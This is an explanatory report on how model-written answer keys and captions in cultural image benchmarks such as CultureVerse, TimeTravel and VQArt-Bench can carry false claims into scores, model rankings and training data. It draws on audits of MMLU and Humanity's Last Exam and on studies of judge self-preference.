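The prompt requires the same information about every concept: its origin, what makes it unique, when it was created or became significant, its historical background, its meaning today and any stories or legends. It has no instruction to leave out or mark what the model doesn't know. Its two example answers are about Peking duck and the White House, which are both very well documented. A minor shrine may have little written history, but a model that follows these examples would probably still write a confident paragraph about it. The researchers reduced this risk in the test set by choosing more common concepts for it, but the rarer ones stayed in the training set.

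The test set has 11,085 concepts and 31,382 questions of three types. Recognition questions ask what the image shows, knowledge questions ask about background, and scene questions put the concept into a short scenario. Only the knowledge and scene questions depend on the introductions. The total is nearly 1,900 short of three questions per concept, partly because GPT-4o refused to write some.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models, all of which are now old:

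| Model | Recognition | Knowledge | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.67% | 90.86% | 96.16% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81.88% | 87.03% | 93.60% |
| Best open model in each column | 75.51% | 73.72% | 89.82% |

GPT-4o scored highest on knowledge questions, at 90.86%, but this score measures agreement with answers that GPT-4o itself had derived from model-written text. It still missed about 9% of them. During the test it no longer had the concept's name or the introduction, so it may have misidentified some pictures or given a different fact from the one in the introduction. The researchers don't separate these causes.

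They suggest that models do best on scene questions because the scenario provides helpful context. Weak wrong options may be another reason. In the Peking Opera sample, two of the four options for what the face paint symbolises are the weather in the story and the importance of technology. A model could reject both without seeing the picture or knowing anything about Chinese theatre.

### A caption and a picture

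I-HallA tests image generators. The generator draws a picture from a caption, and a vision-language model then answers questions about the picture. I-HallA rates the picture as more accurate when more of the answers match the key.

Ten graduate students took 200 captions, half on science and half on history, from five textbooks, along with a correct figure for each. They had five image generators draw every caption ten times and kept each generator's most clearly mistaken drawing. The captions are short, such as "A molecule of methane" or "Comb-pattern pottery BCE 8000", and don't specify what a correct picture has to include, so the researchers got that information from GPT-4o. They showed it the textbook figure and, separately, a false drawing by OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and asked five times whether each picture was factual and why. They kept the reasons only when the verdict was right, and the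 students revised them. GPT-4o then wrote five questions per caption, based on the caption and the revised reasons, and the students reviewed the questions.

In this procedure, the researchers knew in advance which pictures were correct, a safeguard that the CultureVerse introductions lacked. They needed it because GPT-4o was much more likely to accept a false historical picture than to reject a true one. It gave the right verdict at most once in five attempts for 36 of the 100 false history drawings, but for only 4 of the 100 correct history figures. In science the numbers were 15 and 9. A model can also give wrong reasons for a correct verdict. It might rightly reject a drawing of a temple but give the wrong number of columns for the real building, and that number could then become an answer.

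Lim and colleagues limited the questions to what a viewer can see. Their prompt rules out asking which art movement *The Scream* belongs to, for example. But a viewer can't tell from the picture alone whether it is accurate. If a drawing shows a patterned pot, it takes archaeological evidence to know whether potters of the period depicted made that pattern.

The textbook figures can also be used to test the key, because they should get full marks. With GPT-4o answering the questions, they scored 0.856 in science and 0.873 in history, and all five answers matched the key for only about half of them. DALL-E 3's drawings scored 0.661 in science and 0.666 in history, and those of the four Stable Diffusion models scored 0.309 to 0.398 in science and 0.533 to 0.579 in history.

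Lim and colleagues attribute the missing points to noise in the questions or to the limits of the answering model. The model's limits can have a large effect. When GPT-4 Turbo answered the questions instead, the history figures from the textbooks scored only 0.652, slightly below the drawings by Stable Diffusion XL. A mismatch with the key is therefore weak evidence of a mistake in the picture, though the scores alone can't show how many of the key's answers are wrong.

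### An incomplete museum record

TimeTravel covers 10,250 objects from 266 cultures, including coins, manuscripts, tools and statues. Ghaboura and colleagues collected the images and catalogue data from museum websites, where many records had no title, date or account of the subjects depicted. They used GPT-4o to write descriptions from whatever data was available. According to the appendix of the conference version, GPT-4o wrote the initial drafts for the dataset, and specialists in history and archaeology then reviewed and edited them.

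The paper prints two records alongside GPT-4o's text. The first is for a silver coin from Gupta India, which the museum dates to "456-467 (about)". GPT-4o kept the uncertainty by writing "approximately", and it correctly described the king's portrait and the peacock on the back. But it ended by linking the coin to a "reverence for nature characteristic of this era". That claim may be true, but GPT-4o didn't get it from the printed record, which contains nothing about attitudes to nature.

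The second record is for a polished piece of Maya jade with six drilled holes. The museum lists three find spots, Tzimin Kax, Hatzcap Ceel and Cahal Pichik, with a question mark after each. GPT-4o dropped the question marks and described the jade as "unearthed at find spots such as" these three, presenting uncertain locations as fact. It was also inconsistent about the object's purpose, repeating the museum's term "votive object", meaning a religious offering, but later saying that the jade "may have had ceremonial or religious significance".

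Both texts are examples of GPT-4o's output, and the reviewers may have corrected them before release, so they show how an error can arise at this step but not that the final answer key contains it. An error is easier to catch when the record covers the point in question. Anyone comparing the jade text with the museum's entry could see that the question marks were missing, but checking the claim about Gupta attitudes to nature would take a specialist, because the record doesn't cover it.

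TimeTravel's answer key consists of these descriptions, so scoring a model means comparing its paragraph with the one in the key. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two texts share. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order, and METEOR also counts synonyms as matches. SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations that the texts mention, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of their meaning. A model judge rates coherence, factual accuracy and suitability to the context. A higher score is better on all six measures.

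| Model | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L | SPICE | BERTScore | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | **0.019** | 0.240 | **0.174** | **0.096** | **0.848** | **0.301** |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.015 | **0.266** | 0.169 | 0.093 | 0.843 | 0.250 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.012 | 0.242 | 0.147 | 0.065 | 0.818 | 0.273 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.011 | 0.247 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.831 | 0.230 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL | 0.014 | 0.265 | 0.163 | 0.077 | 0.838 | 0.175 |
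| Llama-3.2-Vision | 0.010 | 0.207 | 0.161 | 0.059 | 0.815 | 0.123 |
| LLaVA-Next | 0.012 | 0.235 | 0.162 | 0.065 | 0.836 | 0.116 |

*Scores from the conference version, rounded to three decimals. Bold marks the highest in each column.*

GPT-4o led on five of the six measures and came fifth on the other, METEOR, where the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored highest. The model judge also preferred GPT-4o's descriptions in eight of the ten regions, all but Egypt and, very narrowly, the British Isles. But the same version of GPT-4o had drafted the reference descriptions, so its lead is hard to interpret.

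The first five measures give higher scores to text that resembles the reference, whether or not the reference is true. If the jade text had stayed in the answer key unchanged, a model that wrote "unearthed at Tzimin Kax" would probably have matched it better than one that wrote "find spot uncertain". A low score doesn't prove that a description is false either, since two accurate descriptions of the same vase can share few phrases.

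The figures also changed between versions. In the February 2025 preprint, Ghaboura and colleagues reported a BLEU score of 0.176 for GPT-4o, about nine times the score in the conference version. The other models' BLEU scores fell by similar factors, and the conference version doesn't explain the change. The leader on each measure stayed the same, so the ranking at the top is more dependable than the exact BLEU values.

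### A long article

VQArt-Bench gave its author model the most source material. Alfarano and colleagues downloaded about 30,000 images with their Wikipedia texts and discarded any article shorter than 400 words. They wanted questions that a viewer could answer from the picture, so they had a model extract only the sentences describing how the artwork looks.

An article about a painting often describes other works too, such as an earlier version by the same artist. If the model keeps one of those sentences during this extraction, the resulting question will be about something that isn't in the picture. The other three datasets mostly avoid this problem. The researchers gave the model only the text at this step, because showing it the picture could lead it to add descriptions that weren't in the article.

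Four "agents", each a model with one fixed task, then produced the questions. The first proposed topics. Alfarano and colleagues found this step "really prone to hallucinate facts", even though the agent was given a description, so they required it to quote the shortest passage that contained the answer to each proposed question. The second agent wrote an open question, the third turned it into a multiple-choice question, and the fourth rejected any that were trivial, badly written or impossible to answer clearly from the image. People also reviewed a quarter of the results.

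The quoted passage makes the answer much easier to check, because a reader can compare it with a particular sentence. But the passage shows only that the answer has a source, and the source may be wrong, as the Berlin Museum's "Salome" was. The shortest passage may also leave out a qualification. An agent could quote "mourning for the Song dynasty" from the curator's sentence about the broken bough and omit both "some historians" and the point about the inscription. Asking for the whole sentence or paragraph would reduce this risk.

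A builder can introduce errors when turning even a good source into questions. Alfarano and colleagues give an example from AQUA, an older art dataset that used fixed rules instead of a language model to write questions. One question asks what animal is on the shirt in a painting, although there is no such animal. They attribute this error to a program that misread the painting's description.

Language models write more natural questions than fixed rules do, but answering those questions can require finer judgements. In one demonstration, the agents wrote a question about which single element of a painting of the Virgin Mary "most directly underscores" a doctrine about her. The options included the crescent moon under her feet and a mirror held by an angel. Both are traditional symbols of Mary, so the correct answer depends on which one underscores the doctrine more directly, and a curator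 describing the painting may never have ranked them.

The finished benchmark has 14,463 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 answered 71% correctly, ahead of the open model Kimi-VL at 67% and GPT-4o at 64%. The weakest of the 14 models, InstructBLIP-Vicuna, scored 24%, about what guessing would achieve. Most models did worst at counting and best at reasoning about the scene. Alfarano and colleagues attribute this partly to more believable wrong options in the counting questions. If so, the apparent weakness in counting comes partly from how the third agent wrote the options. The paper doesn't name the model behind the agents, so readers can't tell whether it was also tested.

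In these four datasets, the author model received the least material where the questions required the most background. CultureVerse's questions cover history and legends, but the model that wrote its introductions had only a name and a country. VQArt-Bench started from long articles but removed artists' biographies and historical background before writing any questions. The requirement to quote a passage would also work for background questions about dates, makers and symbolism, wherever a reliable text about the object exists.

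## What a wrong answer key does to scores and rankings

When an answer key contains a false claim, models that repeat the claim get a point and models that answer correctly don't. If all models repeated the key's errors equally often, their scores would be wrong but their ranking would mostly stay the same. The ranking could change if some models, such as the one that wrote the background text, repeat those errors more often than others.

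### The scoring formula

For a multiple-choice benchmark with one keyed answer per question, let *e* be the share of questions whose keyed answer is wrong. Let *a* be a model's accuracy on the correctly keyed questions, and *s* the chance that it picks the keyed answer on a wrongly keyed one.

The correctly keyed questions make up 1 − *e* of the test and add (1 − *e*)*a* to the score. On the rest, the model earns points only by giving the false answer, which adds *es*. So

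> observed accuracy = (1 − *e*)*a* + *es*

A perfect model has *a* = 1 and *s* = 0, so it scores 1 − *e*. If 8% of the keyed answers are wrong, it gets 92%, and any model that scores higher must have given some false answers.

The next example also uses *e* = 0.08. All of its numbers are illustrative.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on correctly keyed questions (*a*) | 80% | 76% |
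| Chance of giving a wrong keyed answer (*s*) | 2% | 70% |
| Points from correctly keyed questions | 73.6 | 69.9 |
| Points from wrongly keyed questions | 0.2 | 5.6 |
| Observed accuracy | 73.8% | 75.5% |

Model A is better on every question with a sound key, yet B ranks above it. In general, B overtakes A when

> e(s_B − s_A) > (1 − e)(a_A − a_B)

The left side is the 5.4 points B gains by repeating the key's errors, and the right side is the 3.7 points it loses through lower accuracy. With these two models, B would score higher whenever more than about 5.6% of the keyed answers were wrong. But at *e* = 0.08, even the largest possible difference in *s* could not overturn a lead in *a* of more than 8.7 points, so an error rate of that size mainly affects the ranking of closely matched models.

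Whether a score is too high or too low also depends on *t*, the chance that the model gives the true answer to a wrongly keyed question. The model's real accuracy is (1 − *e*)*a* + *et*, so the faulty key changes its score by *e*(*s* − *t*). The score is too high if the model repeats the false answers more often than it gives the true ones, and too low if it does the opposite.

### Shared mistakes

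The example depends on B's high value of *s*. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured something close to *s*: how often two models that both miss a question choose the same wrong answer. They used answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard.

When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Even unrelated models can agree more often than chance when one wrong option is especially plausible, but these differences are large.

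After allowing for accuracy, the researchers found that models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on Hugging Face. A shared architecture added about 8 points on Hugging Face. These increases are modest, and agreement between unrelated models is already high. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining errors coincided, so a strong model from a rival company may also repeat many of the author model's mistakes. Models sold by different companies can even make nearly identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

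In a second experiment, the researchers used one model's answers as the key and rescored all the other models against it. Each key overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied it and underrated more accurate ones. Some keys also greatly overrated other models from the same company. The difference *s* − *t* explains the pattern. On questions where the key is wrong, weaker models tend to give the same wrong answer, while stronger models more often answer correctly. This is the closest experiment to a model-written cultural benchmark, but its questions came from existing multiple-choice tests, and the models did not write any background text.

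Agreement among models can't show whether the models or the answer key is right, either. *MMLU-Pro* is a set of more than 12,000 hard questions with up to ten options each. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 of them that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. If the models had chosen at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied by question, spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%, and on some questions all 37 chose the same option. The models may share a misconception on those questions, or the key may be wrong.

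*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) comes closer to measuring *s* itself. Item response theory is a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability from the pattern of answers. The audit used it to flag questions with odd answer patterns. Of the flagged questions, 81% had wrong or subjective labels, compared with 3% of the others.

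The audit also examined reward models, which score answers to guide training. One leading reward model agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers may have trained it on the benchmark's data or tuned it too closely to the benchmark. If 8% of the keys are wrong, a 40-point difference in *s* could overturn a lead of about 3.5 points. That is less than in the invented example, but enough to reorder models near the top of many leaderboards.

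### Separating shared errors from better knowledge

An author model may score high simply because it knows more. Dataset builders usually pick a strong model to write their text, and a strong model should also do well on the questions. In the formula, greater knowledge would be a high *a*, while shared errors would be a high *s*. The author model would lead in either case.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tried to separate similarity from accuracy. They gave 39 models the same 8,707 questions with and without answer options. Nine model judges marked the answers written without options as right or wrong. The judges had no reference answers, so each in effect supplied its own answer key.

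The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure how similar each model was to each judge:

> similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the average probability that the two models choose the same option. Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree by chance. Similarity corrects for expected agreement because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. A similarity of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement.

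The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). When the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations between similarity and score fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, so the advantage comes partly from accuracy and partly from similarity. The effect may be smaller today, because the models are old and it was generally weaker for the larger judges.

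A benchmark builder can separate the two explanations by having another model or a group of experts rewrite the answer key, then rescoring the models' existing answers. The images, questions and options should stay the same, because new questions could be easier or harder. Suppose the model that wrote the original key leads by six points under that key. If its lead shrinks to one point under the experts' key, the other five came from the original key, whereas an unchanged lead would mean that the model knows more. This test would show how much of GPT-4o's lead on CultureVerse and TimeTravel reflects knowledge.

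A second model can write a replacement key cheaply, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Experts are better, and they can start with the questions on which the two models' keys differ. They should also check a random sample of the other questions, because comparing the keys doesn't reveal errors that both models made.

### Free-text references

When the answer key consists of paragraphs, a model can gain from resembling the author model even where the author made no mistakes. Measures of word overlap reward the author's phrasing along with its facts. Suppose the reference for the invented plum painting reads "Wang Mian painted this plum in 1365", and the true date is 1355. A simple measure might count how many of an answer's words also appear in the reference:

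| Answer | Date | Words shared |
|---|---|---|
| Wang Mian painted this plum in 1365 | False | 7 of 7 |
| Wang Mian painted this plum in 1355 | True | 6 of 7 |
| In 1365 the artist Wang Mian finished the work | False | 4 of 9 |
| The artist Wang Mian finished the work in 1355 | True | 3 of 9 |

Phrasing an answer differently from the reference lowers its score by more than half, which is more than it loses by correcting the false date, since that changes only one word. The wording-based measures used for TimeTravel are more sophisticated but have the same weakness.

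The choice of facts also affects the score. One accurate description of the plum might cover the seals and the inscription, and another might cover the season and the symbolism. If the author model wrote about the symbolism, a model with similar habits will score higher than one that writes about the seals. This advantage would remain even if experts removed every false statement from the reference, because more than one selection of facts can be correct.

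A model judge can handle differences in wording, but it has its own biases. *UDA* (2025) had several large models judge pairs of answers to the same prompts, then compared each judge's ratings of its own answers with the other judges' ratings of them. On Arena Hard, a set of open-ended prompts, the difference ranged from −38% to +90%. Some judges overrated their own answers and others underrated them, so a benchmark builder can't correct for self-preference by subtracting a fixed amount.

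Using a different model as the judge doesn't fully solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judges favoured answers from their own model family, or from models that behaved like them. It also warns that a simple comparison can't separate this bias from real differences in quality. Some researchers separate the two by using tasks with checkable answers, but a museum-style paragraph has no such answer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tries to reduce self-preference on open-ended tasks by changing the style of the responses and the data used in a model's later training. Both are likely to be similar within a model family.

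The model that wrote the reference, the model under test and the judge model can all affect a single free-text score. A model may have an advantage when it is tested against references it wrote, but this is an inference from how the measures and judges work, and the size of any advantage is unknown. A benchmark builder could estimate it by rescoring answers against revised references. Having an editor reword the references without changing their facts would show the effect of style, and having experts correct the facts while otherwise keeping the wording would show the effect of errors. References that experts write from scratch would also show the effect of which facts are included.

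### Audits of general benchmarks

The formula is only useful with some idea of how large *e* is, and audits of general benchmarks have found a wide range. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) examined a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects that was then the most widely used test of general knowledge. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each subject. The researchers estimated that 6.49% of all the questions had some error, including unclear wording, more than one correct answer, and wrong keys. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors, and 33% had a wrong key.

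Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the virology questions as published, but tied for first with three other models on the sound questions alone. Small differences in score can produce large differences in rank, and Llama had trailed the leader by only three points on the published questions.

In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. Gema and colleagues suggest that these models had memorised the test, which would be another way to get a high *s*. MMLU's errors also complicate the findings of Kim and colleagues, because Helm uses MMLU questions. Where the key is wrong, two models that both give the true answer count as sharing a mistake.

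*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has a much higher error rate. It collected very hard questions from experts in many fields, rejected any that leading models could already answer, and had human reviewers check the rest in two stages. Removing questions that models can answer makes a test harder, but it also raises the share of wrong keys. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong key. If the screening models answer 80% of the 950 correctly keyed questions, 190 of those remain. If they match 10% of the wrong keys, 45 of those remain. Screening alone has raised the share of wrong keys from 5% to 19%.

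Image benchmarks show the same effect. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited ImageNet-Hard, a collection of photographs that image models tend to misclassify, and estimated that about 40% of the labels in its annotated sample were wrong. When the auditors also accepted the corrected labels, the best model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 53.0%.

Outside researchers soon questioned the exam's answers. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a July 2025 audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation, which concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then reviewed all 2,500 questions. Experts judged each question and answer, several models attempted each question eight times, and a second group of experts made the final decision. The review passed 668 questions unchanged,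 repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores.

The researchers tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, and tabulated the scores of seven:

| Model | All questions | Questions with a repaired text or answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
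| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% → 38.2% | 14.2% → 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% |

GPT-5.2 went from third to first on the repaired questions, but the order on the full test did not change, probably because the errors had lowered every model's score by a broadly similar amount. Before the repair, the models scored only 8% to 20% on these questions. These scores are a rough estimate of *s* because they measure how often each model matched the faulty version, so the models rarely reproduced the human question writers' mistakes.

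Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more from the repaired answer keys than its rivals did. A more serious concern is that the repairs were based partly on models' answers, so some of the new keys may have moved towards the answers models tend to give.

Ansari and colleagues asked physicists to review the 98 physics questions on the exam that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. The physicists blamed the question or its answer key in 86 cases, the grading in four and the model in only eight. Removing the 86 faulty questions raised the model's score from 47.3% of 202 questions to 78.7% of 116.

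Those two percentages correspond to about 96 and 91 correct answers, so the rise comes from the shorter test. Removing the 86 questions is fair if they were faulty, but the choice of questions to audit favours GPT-5.6 Sol because the physicists did not check those where its answer matched the key. Some of those keys may also be wrong. Claude Fable 5 had almost the same original score, 47.0%, and reached 75.7% on the shorter test. An audit that started from the questions Fable was marked wrong on might have narrowed or reversed the gap between the two models.

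An answer key can be wrong even when specialists write it for their own unpublished problems. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 50 new calculations in theoretical physics and at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers as errors. When they went back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. After the corrections, all of these answers were right, and Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

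This kind of check can find only the errors that a model doesn't share. If Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to look again. That is unlikely when the answer is a long decimal number that nobody can guess, but much more likely when the question is about a vase and has four options.

### Applying the audits to cultural questions

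The error rates come from other subjects and from answer keys that people wrote, so they don't transfer to cultural benchmarks. The direction of the effect may not transfer either. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, wrong keys made strong models look weaker than they were. But a false claim in model-written background text is there because it was probable under the model that wrote it, and it may be probable under other models too. Their *s* could then exceed their *t*, and the benchmark would overstate their ability.

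A strong model's disagreement with the key is also weaker evidence of an error in cultural subjects than in physics, where the model can redo the calculation. It can't deduce the year a potter fired a dish if the year isn't in its training data or the text it's given. Several models might all call an American vase Dutch because it looks Dutch, and an auditor who trusted their agreement would replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Disagreement is still a good reason to check the museum's catalogue.

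Builders still need to audit the questions that models get right as well as those they get wrong. When a model wrote the answer key, most of the errors may be in the questions that models get right. Builders should also be careful about removing questions that are too easy. If the screening model doesn't share the author model's mistakes, this step raises the share of wrong keys among the remaining questions, as in the example of 1,000 questions. If the author model does the screening, it may remove many of its own errors along with the easy questions, but it will leave those it makes only some of the time.

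Auditors also need a category for answers that nobody can confirm or refute. Among the questions that failed the first check in *HLE-Verified*, 37% of the mathematics answers were wrong, and nearly all the rest were valid. In the humanities and social sciences, fewer than 30% of the answers were valid, and most of the others were uncertain rather than wrong. Part of this difference comes from the procedure, since Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences. But they chose those subjects because experts in them can reach verdicts that others can reproduce, which is often impossible for a claim about what a motif meant.

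Some apparent errors occur because the question leaves out context. Gema and colleagues found law questions that were based on American law but didn't specify it, and a question on perceived corruption in Ethiopia for which two reputable sources gave conflicting answers. The earlier question about what the plum blossom symbolises has the same fault. Naming a period or a source would often fix such questions.

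Suppose a share *d* of the questions is disputed, with two equally defensible answers of which the key accepts only one. A fully informed person who chooses between them at random loses half of these points and scores 1 − *e* − *d*/2, which is 87% with 8% wrong keys and 10% disputed questions. The author model loses none of these points if it chooses the same interpretation when answering as it did when writing the key. Accepting both answers, or removing the disputed questions, would remove this advantage.

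## How false claims reach training data and later models

A false claim in an answer key distorts scores, but it can last much longer if developers also train models on it. Model-written background text reaches training data by several routes. A dataset builder may split one pipeline's output into test and training sets, or have a model write captions only for training. Developers also collect text from the web, which includes articles and papers that a model helped to write. Museums and reference works, which builders tend to trust, may also publish generated text.

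### A training set from the same pipeline as the test

CultureVerse comes with a training set of 196,673 questions. Liu and colleagues had people check the test questions but relied on automatic checks for the training set. They then fine-tuned (further trained) four open models on the training set and called the results CultureVLM.

| Model | Recognition | Knowledge | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 51.19% → 88.03% | 48.13% → 90.87% | 72.44% → 95.66% |
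| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 53.05% → 89.72% | 38.51% → 92.20% | 61.40% → 96.09% |
| Phi-3-Vision 4B | 54.85% → 87.53% | 56.43% → 90.84% | 79.09% → 95.77% |
| LLaMA-3.2-Vision 11B | 71.87% → 89.13% | 73.72% → 91.49% | 87.86% → 96.20% |
| GPT-4o, without fine-tuning | 84.67% | 90.86% | 96.16% |

On the knowledge questions, the smaller LLaVA model gained almost 43 points and matched GPT-4o, which had written the questions. All four models ended within 1.4 points of GPT-4o's score.

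The training set covers every concept in the test set but uses different pictures. If the introduction to a concept contains an invented date, that date can appear in both the training text and the answer key. Liu and colleagues don't specify whether the two sets shared their introductions. Even if the introductions were generated separately, the same prompt would probably have produced many of the same mistakes.

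The training answers also omit the source of their claims. For each knowledge or scene question, a model received the introduction as a "hint", along with an instruction not to mention it, and wrote an explanation leading to an answer. The fine-tuned models therefore learned to state the introduction's claims as if they were common knowledge.

This kind of training raises *s*, the scoring formula's term for the chance that a model gives the keyed answer when the key is wrong. If 1% of the test keys are wrong and training raises *s* from 30% to 100%, the model gains 0.7 percentage points by learning false claims, and this gain looks the same in the results as real progress.

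Annotators judged 3.5% of the knowledge questions and 6.8% of the scene questions in the test set to be faulty, and the researchers corrected or removed them. If the training questions had the same error rates and were split evenly among the three types, about 7,700 would be faulty. The real number could be higher because the training set includes the rarer concepts, though not every faulty question contains a false claim. The test set probably still has some errors, because ten annotators covered 188 countries and their searches could miss a plausible mistake that is repeated on the web.

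Shared errors still can't explain most of a 43-point gain, because repeating them can't add more points than the percentage of questions with wrong answer keys. In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the smaller LLaVA model only on questions about Oceania, which has about 3% of the concepts. Its score on knowledge questions from all regions rose from 48.13% to 73.78%, which is 60% of the full gain. Facts about Australia and New Zealand can't have helped much with Kenyan or Peruvian traditions. The model more likely learned how GPT-4o words its questions and wrong options, and how to format its answers. Training on all regions added another 17 points, some of which could come from learning facts, true or false, about the tested concepts.

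The same model improved by only about 7% on average on CVQA, a cultural benchmark that native speakers and cultural experts helped make. Some of what it learned was evidently useful elsewhere. CVQA covers different concepts in a different style, so the smaller gain doesn't measure how much false material the model absorbed. A test of fine-tuning would be more convincing if it used concepts missing from the training set and an answer key that people wrote independently.

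A developer who checked only general benchmarks wouldn't notice the problem. The fine-tuned models' scores on ScienceQA, which tests school science, and TextVQA, which tests reading text in pictures, changed by less than one point.

### Captions written for training

Some builders write synthetic captions only to train a model, so there may be no answer key to check. *CultureCLIP* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used such captions to train CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a text match, to distinguish things that look alike but differ in meaning. For example, Yuelao, the Chinese god of love and marriage, and Taishang Laojun, a Daoist patriarch, both appear as elderly deities. Viewers who know the tradition recognise Yuelao by his red thread and Taishang Laojun by his alchemy furnace.

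The vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL did nearly all the writing. It selected concepts from Wikipedia, proposed others itself, matched each with a lookalike and wrote the captions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated pictures from the captions. Qwen2.5-VL then scored each picture from 1 to 5 for realism, consistency with the caption and how correctly it showed the concept's cultural features. The researchers discarded any picture with a score of 1 or an average below 3. About 74% of roughly 100,000 pictures passed.

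CLIP learns from such pairs by reducing a loss. For one image, it is

> loss = −log [ exp(sim(image, own text)/τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(image, text *k*)/τ) ]

Here *sim* is the similarity CLIP calculates, and *τ* controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from poor ones. The sum covers the image's own text, the texts of other images in the same batch and the lookalike's text. Training raises the image's similarity to its own text, whether or not that text is true, and lowers its similarity to the rest.

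Suppose Qwen2.5-VL wrongly wrote that people hang blue lanterns at a certain festival. Stable Diffusion would draw blue lanterns, and CLIP would learn to connect the festival with them. The picture would match its caption, so it would seem to confirm the false claim in the record. This can't happen when builders use photographs of the real festival.

The cultural fidelity score should catch such cases, but the model that wrote the captions also gave the scores. Huang and colleagues asked three PhD-level experts to score a sample of the images, and the experts gave lower average scores in all eight categories:

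| Category | Model judge's fidelity score | Experts' fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| Art | 4.09 | 2.92 |
| Architecture | 4.00 | 2.92 |
| Clothing | 4.00 | 3.43 |
| Animals and plants | 4.28 | 3.80 |
| Festivals | 3.99 | 3.53 |
| Cuisine | 3.75 | 3.55 |
| Symbols | 3.98 | 3.83 |
| Daily life | 4.15 | 4.10 |

*Average scores after filtering, from 1 to 5.*

The judge also gave nearly every festival picture about the same score. Its standard deviation was 0.06, compared with 1.01 for the experts, so it hardly separated good pictures from bad ones. These scores are for the pictures, and Stable Diffusion may have caused some of the faults, so the scores don't show how many captions contained false statements.

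Fine-tuning CLIP on the unfiltered pictures in this data raised its accuracy on GlobalRG-Grounding, one of three cultural benchmarks, from 63.98% to 69.47%. The filter made little difference on this benchmark. With the filtered set the score was 69.67%, 0.2 points higher, while changing the number of weights trained lowered it by about 4 points. The task was to pick the statement that best fits an image, so a model could improve by linking the red thread to Yuelao even if its training captions got his legend wrong.

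### Articles and papers on the web

Developers who collect text from the web can't see how each page was written. Wikipedia is one of their most common sources. According to its WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of volunteers who look for generated text, an article about an invented fortress called Amberlihisar appeared there in January 2023 and passed the review for new articles. Editors discovered only in December that the fortress was fictional, and then deleted the article.

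The hoax article about the Amberlihisar fortress, preserved in Wikipedia's *List of hoaxes on Wikipedia/Amberlihisar*, was believable because its setting was real. It said that Mehmed the Conqueror built the fortress in Trabzon, Turkey, in 1466 to defend against the Aq Qoyunlu. Mehmed, Trabzon and the Aq Qoyunlu are all real, and an Ottoman fortress there would be unremarkable. The article ran to 2,000 words, according to TechSpot, which spells the name "Amberlisihar". A dataset builder who downloaded Wikipedia that summer could have used the article as a source for questions about Turkish landmarks, and it would have passed a 400-word minimum. There is no evidence that anyone did this, or that a model learned about the fortress.

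In a subtler case, the volunteers found an article about a beetle with generated paragraphs that cited real but off-topic German and French sources. The French one was about crabs. A program that checked only whether the citations existed would have accepted them. The volunteers also noticed that models without precise information describe generic features, such as the fertile farmland of a village that is actually in an arid mountain range. The museum descriptions in *Polytropos* were similarly skewed toward the typical.

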